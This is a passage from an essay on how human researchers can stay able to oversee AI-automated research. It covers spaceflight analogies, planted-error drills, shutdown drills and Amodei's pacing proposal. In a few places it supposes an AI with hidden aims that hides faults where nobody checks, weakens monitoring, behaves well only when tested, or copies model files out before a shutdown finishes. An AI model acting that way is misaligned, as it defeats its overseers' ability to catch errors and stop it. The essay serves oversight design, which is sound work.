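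AI companies invite some outside criticism. Anthropic planned to show some external reviewers the redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of its training mistake. Such reviewers can criticise a company's evidence, but unlike NASA, they cannot withhold permission to proceed. The comparison with NASA therefore supports keeping some of the skilled people outside the companies and giving them enough authority to act on what they find.

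### What role should people keep?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, argue that developers should build AI specifically to do research with people, rather than pursue AI that improves itself without them. People and AI would work together on everything from choosing a problem to analysing errors, and developers would measure how well the AI collaborates. People would learn alongside the AI and have more chances to steer it. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster as well as safer, because people and AI are currently good at different things. Working together would also make practice part of people's ordinary work, as landing by hand was for shuttle commanders.

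They report no experiment comparing joint research with autonomous research, and they expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. People who collaborate with AI can also end up merely approving its work. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), the developers of an AI system report that people made the final choice in 85.5 percent of decisions about methods and parameters. Yet over four weeks, the median number of actions AI agents took per human instruction rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The researchers kept their authority, but each decision came to depend on more work than one person could inspect.

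Lermen doubts that people could keep up with many fast automated researchers. If 10,000 of them each produced 1,000 tokens (roughly, short words) a second, they would write about 10<sup>12</sup> tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about 10<sup>8</sup> words a day, or one ten-thousandth as much. Growth in computing could reduce that share to about one millionth by 2030. People would have to rely on summaries written by an AI they could trust, and building such an AI is one of the aims of alignment research.

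However, people can oversee a process without reading everything it produces. Apollo's controllers did not check every calculation by the lander's computer, and on Apollo 11 they approved the landing because the lander was still on course. The accuracy of a random sample also depends mainly on the sample's size, so checking 100 random documents would reveal a common fault almost as well among a billion documents as among ten thousand. Lermen's argument is more convincing for rare errors and errors that an AI conceals.

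Carlsmith proposes judging research partly by how it was produced. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, and by considering its authors' reputation and the review it went through, which is process-focused. For AI, developers could study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. They might train it on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it at difficulty 2, where people can still check the answers. The result would help them decide how far to trust its answers at difficulty 3, which people cannot check. This approach would fail if the model was covertly pursuing its own aims and behaved well only where people could check.

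Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that people can test by experiment or formal proof, and less hopeful about conceptual questions, which they can judge only by thinking. He also argues that automating research does not require people to give up oversight. They could watch the work as AI produced it and intervene only when they found a problem. In spaceflight terms, that would put them in cold reserve, so they would have to get their practice elsewhere.

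Others expect AI to do most of the checking as well. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he wanted AI to take over 99 or 99.9 percent of alignment research tasks, so that researchers could produce 100 or 1,000 times as much. By January 2026 he had moved to Anthropic, and he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was doing most of the work of reading transcripts of models' behaviour and was also running automated audits for misbehaviour. Leike thinks people need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest, including aligning a superintelligence.

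This is most plausible for problems with clear measures of success. Anthropic considers it comparatively safe to automate work on known alignment failures, because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, measures the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tests this approach on ten such failures but cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Leike concedes that Anthropic has made little progress on difficult tasks without clear measures of success.

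AI systems that check research may also share the blind spots of the AI systems that produce it. Suppose ten AI-written papers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden links between errors to be more common in AI research than in human research, because AI agents share training and data. The shuttle carried a separately programmed backup computer to guard against a similar danger.

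Leike's plan also depends on human skill while developers are deciding whether to trust the AI. He expects people to understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing because alignment research is "our domain of expertise". This expectation is reasonable for people who learned the subject by doing it, but less so for those who join after AI has taken over most of the work.

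## What would it take to keep AI researchers in practice?

Several practices from crewed spaceflight could help people stay able to judge an AI's work, but each takes time away from research. Their value depends on how much of the AI's output people can check at all.

### How much can people check?

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, each of whom reviews AI-written work for two hours a day. At 20 minutes an item, together they check 600 items a day. The AI produces 3,000 items a day, of which 30, or 1 percent, are faulty. The researchers therefore check a fifth of the output, and if they choose items at random, they see about six of the faults. If they recognise 80 percent of the faults they see, they find about five a day and miss about 25.

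A year later the AI produces 30,000 items a day at the same fault rate, so 300 of them have faults. The researchers still check 600 items and find about five faults, so about 295 get through. More skill would hardly help, because even perfect reviewers would find only six. Doubling the reviewing time would raise the number found to about ten.

Practice is much more useful if the laboratory chooses which items to check. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 items could do serious harm, for instance because they change how the company monitors its AI agents. At the same fault rate, six of these would be faulty.

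| How the researchers use their 600 checks | Dangerous faults found if they recognise 80 percent | Dangerous faults found if they are out of practice and recognise 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all 30,000 items | 0.1 of 6 | 0.06 of 6 |
| On the 600 dangerous items | 4.8 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Choosing which items to check works only while the researchers can check all the dangerous ones each day. If the AI starts producing 6,000 dangerous items a day, they can check a tenth and find about five of 60 faults. The laboratory then needs more reviewers, or it has to slow the dangerous work to 600 items a day. It can leave the other 24,000 items at full speed, which delays far less work than slowing everything.

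Some random checks are still necessary, because people may misjudge which items are dangerous, and an AI with hidden aims could put a fault where nobody looks. If the researchers chose 60 of their daily checks at random, they would sample 1,200 items in a month of 20 working days. They would find about ten faults at the usual rate and about 19 if the rate had doubled.

### Decisions reserved for people

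A laboratory can identify some of the dangerous steps in advance by writing down which decisions only a person may make. Mission Control's rules did something similar, and Apollo crews had to press a key before the computer could start the landing. A laboratory's list might include starting a large training run, changing agents' permissions, and letting a new model help build its successor. This list would complement the lists of permitted AI actions that Chan and colleagues propose.

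Each entry needs a reason, so that later staff know when they can remove the entry. Suppose a person must approve every change to the monitoring software. If the rule exists because agents sometimes misunderstand instructions, the company could drop it once they stop. But if it exists because an agent with hidden aims would want to weaken the monitoring, good performance is not enough to justify dropping it.

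The list is easy to write, but work has to wait for a person at every decision on it. The main objection is that a busy director may sign whatever an AI recommends. A company could require the director to write down, without AI, what evidence would have changed the decision. Writing this takes time too, so the list has to be short.

The opinion piece *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* proposes a stricter version. Developers would have to meet set safety criteria at each level of AI ability before moving to the next, and an independent body could halt them. The proposal is based on the series of Apollo flights before the first landing, the last of which, Apollo 10, descended to within 15 kilometres of the Moon. Criteria are harder to set for AI, because a model that behaves well in a test may have detected that it was being tested.

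### Research without AI

Shuttle commanders and pilots flew the T-38 jet for 15 hours a month, almost a tenth of normal working hours. AI researchers could spend one working day a month without AI, tracing a bug, repeating an old experiment or analysing a result. If progress depended entirely on researchers' hours, this would delay a laboratory's work by about two and a half weeks a year. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the laboratory's AI agents would keep working.

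One day a month is a guess, since nobody has measured how quickly AI researchers lose their skills. It is similar to the monthly docking practice that Johannes and colleagues recommend for cosmonauts. New researchers probably need more time, because Anthropic's trial with Python programmers suggests that people learn to find errors partly by fixing their own.

Competition is the main obstacle. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They expect competitive pressure to make companies automate their research as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike the effect on oversight. If only one company sets aside practice days, it loses research time that its rivals keep.

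Researchers might also be practising a skill they no longer need. To test this, the company could give practice days to a random half of them, and change or drop the exercises if, after a year or two, that half finds no more planted errors than the other half.

### Drills with planted errors

Planted errors can both give researchers practice and measure their skill, as they did for Apollo's flight controllers. A few people who know the laboratory's recent mistakes could write the planted errors. They would have to record each one and remove it before it reached a model in use, because it could do as much harm there as an accidental error.

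The errors need to vary more than the docking views that misled the crew of Soyuz 25. Some items should contain no error, so that reviewers who reject everything also score badly. In others, the error should be deliberately hidden. The Apollo opinion piece recommends tests in which a model tries to undermine its own evaluation, and a planned response to each kind of failure.

Scores based on only a few planted errors are imprecise. A researcher who finds 16 of 20 has a success rate of 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 percent. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. A company could therefore judge a whole team fairly quickly but would need many months to judge one person.

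In the hypothetical laboratory, if one in every 20 items checked were planted, the planted items would take up 5 percent of reviewing time and produce 600 scored reviews a month. The greater danger is that reviewers learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones, especially if their pay depends on the score. Using the scores to decide who needs practice, rather than who gets a bonus, would reduce that danger.

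### Does the stop order work in time?

Korolev refused to let Belyayev try Voskhod 2's manual controls in orbit, so the crew used them for the first time in an emergency. A laboratory can avoid this mistake by stopping a real training run a few times a year, without warning the staff who must carry out the shutdown. An observer would time how long it took to find someone with authority, give the order and end the last process.

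The total time it takes to stop a run matters more than whether each step works. Suppose an agent could copy a model's files out of the company in 40 minutes. If the manager on call takes 30 minutes to answer and the shutdown takes another 15, the agent finishes five minutes before the shutdown does. The crew of Soyuz T-8 ran out of daylight while waiting just as long for permission. The company could let whoever is on duty stop the run first and explain afterwards.

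The observer should also check whether agents can interfere with the order and whether their work moves elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, other models took up most of the computing power.

Four three-hour stops a year would idle a run for about 0.14 percent of the time, although restarting a large run can cause further delay. Drills can remove the excuse that nobody knew how to stop a run, but they cannot show whether a director would stop an expensive one for real while a rival was catching up.

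### A team instead of one approver

Mission Control gave each specialist one system to understand and answer for. Before taking a major step, a laboratory could similarly make one person responsible for the training data, another for the code that grades the model, another for security and another for tests of the model's behaviour. Each would examine the evidence directly and could halt the step.

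This takes scarce experts away from research and makes everyone wait for the slowest of them. Each member of a group can also assume that someone else will object, as happened before the Apollo 1 fire. Requiring each specialist to give a separate decision on one named system makes it harder to stay silent and reveals systems that have no owner. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's training error lasted so long because there was no such owner.

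A company needs people with recent experience for these jobs. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to work on alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the most senior leaders of its work to make models more capable. Their knowledge will be valuable at first, but it may go out of date if they never build models again. Rotating people between research and checking would help keep it current.

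### Exceptions on the record

Companies will sometimes have good reasons to skip a check. NASA's treatment of Crew Dragon suggests that they should record each exception, cite the experience that justifies it, and have outsiders review it. The record should also include an end date and the result that would cancel the exception sooner.

A record without disasters can mislead people about risk. Before Challenger, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. That record alone was consistent with a chance of disaster of up to about 12 percent per flight, since at that rate the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.88<sup>24</sup>, or just under 5 percent. A laboratory that has skipped a check 24 times without visible trouble has even weaker evidence that skipping it is safe, because a research error may stay hidden.

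The Apollo opinion piece says companies should publish what they did not test, what they tested badly, and what the model under evaluation helped to test. Its example of a safety promise that slipped is from Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it would define its fourth level of safeguards before training models that needed the third. According to the piece, one of Anthropic's models reached the third level in May 2025, and the company had not defined the fourth by April 2026.

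A company that publishes such gaps exposes itself to criticism, while a rival that reports less may look safer. Outside reviewers who see every company's exceptions would reduce that disadvantage.

### Amodei's plan

Practice and review become harder if the next model arrives before people have learned the faults of the last one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

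Under the plan, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block any training or release that posed an unacceptable risk.

The plan would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait.

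Researchers could use the wait to study the new model's mistakes before depending on it, as shuttle commanders took over early to get a feel for the vehicle. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes partly to pressure from investors and competitors. In the invented laboratory, researchers could make 6,000 checks in 14 days and about 26,000 in 60.

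Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long a delay the plan would cause. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development. In its model, a 60-to-90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The group expects this to delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

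These forecasts are very uncertain, but they illustrate why it matters which step a company slows. The estimate for the longer wait is generous, because it assumes the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small advances. Lifland wants a longer wait and an immediate pause in AI research while the United States negotiates with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

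David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked the plan from the opposite side of the debate. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Sacks argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise.

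The costs are high. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A start-up approaching the frontier could struggle to pay for anything similar.

But Amodei's proposal is for frontier companies, and most businesses that customise a small model are not among them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as wanting states to stay free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either. Anthropic could still benefit from rules that burden new rivals, so lawmakers should set the threshold without relying on its advice.

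*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), published two weeks before the new essay, raised the more basic difficulty that nobody had settled what pacing meant or how to enforce it. A fixed wait is more concrete than a general call to slow down, but somebody must still decide which models are capable enough to trigger it.

### Which measures already exist?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a team from METR already has employee-like access to the company, and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic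 cannot veto what the researchers publish but can require them to remove certain kinds of confidential information, and METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These evaluators could review exceptions and choose the planted errors, so that a company would not design its own test. Unlike bank examiners, they have no regulatory authority, and Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment.

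OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call in September.

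State laws deal mainly with disclosure and testing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of the law to influence AI policy elsewhere. Toner and colleagues noted in January that the first such laws did not focus on signs of automation in AI research.

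The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The House version of the bill leaves it out, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The two chambers have until 5 January to agree, or the bill dies.

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule about overseers' competence, because it requires organisations to assign oversight to trained people. But it applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and AI research is not on that list.

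Amodei's plan would have outsiders test models and inspect safeguards, but none of its five principles is specifically about whether a company's own reviewers can still find a fault. Lawmakers could add a minimum number of practice hours, as NASA did for the T-38. They could instead require companies to report how many planted errors their reviewers find, and let each company decide how much practice its reviewers need. The second rule fits the evidence better because nobody knows how many hours are enough, but it would work only if outsiders chose the errors.
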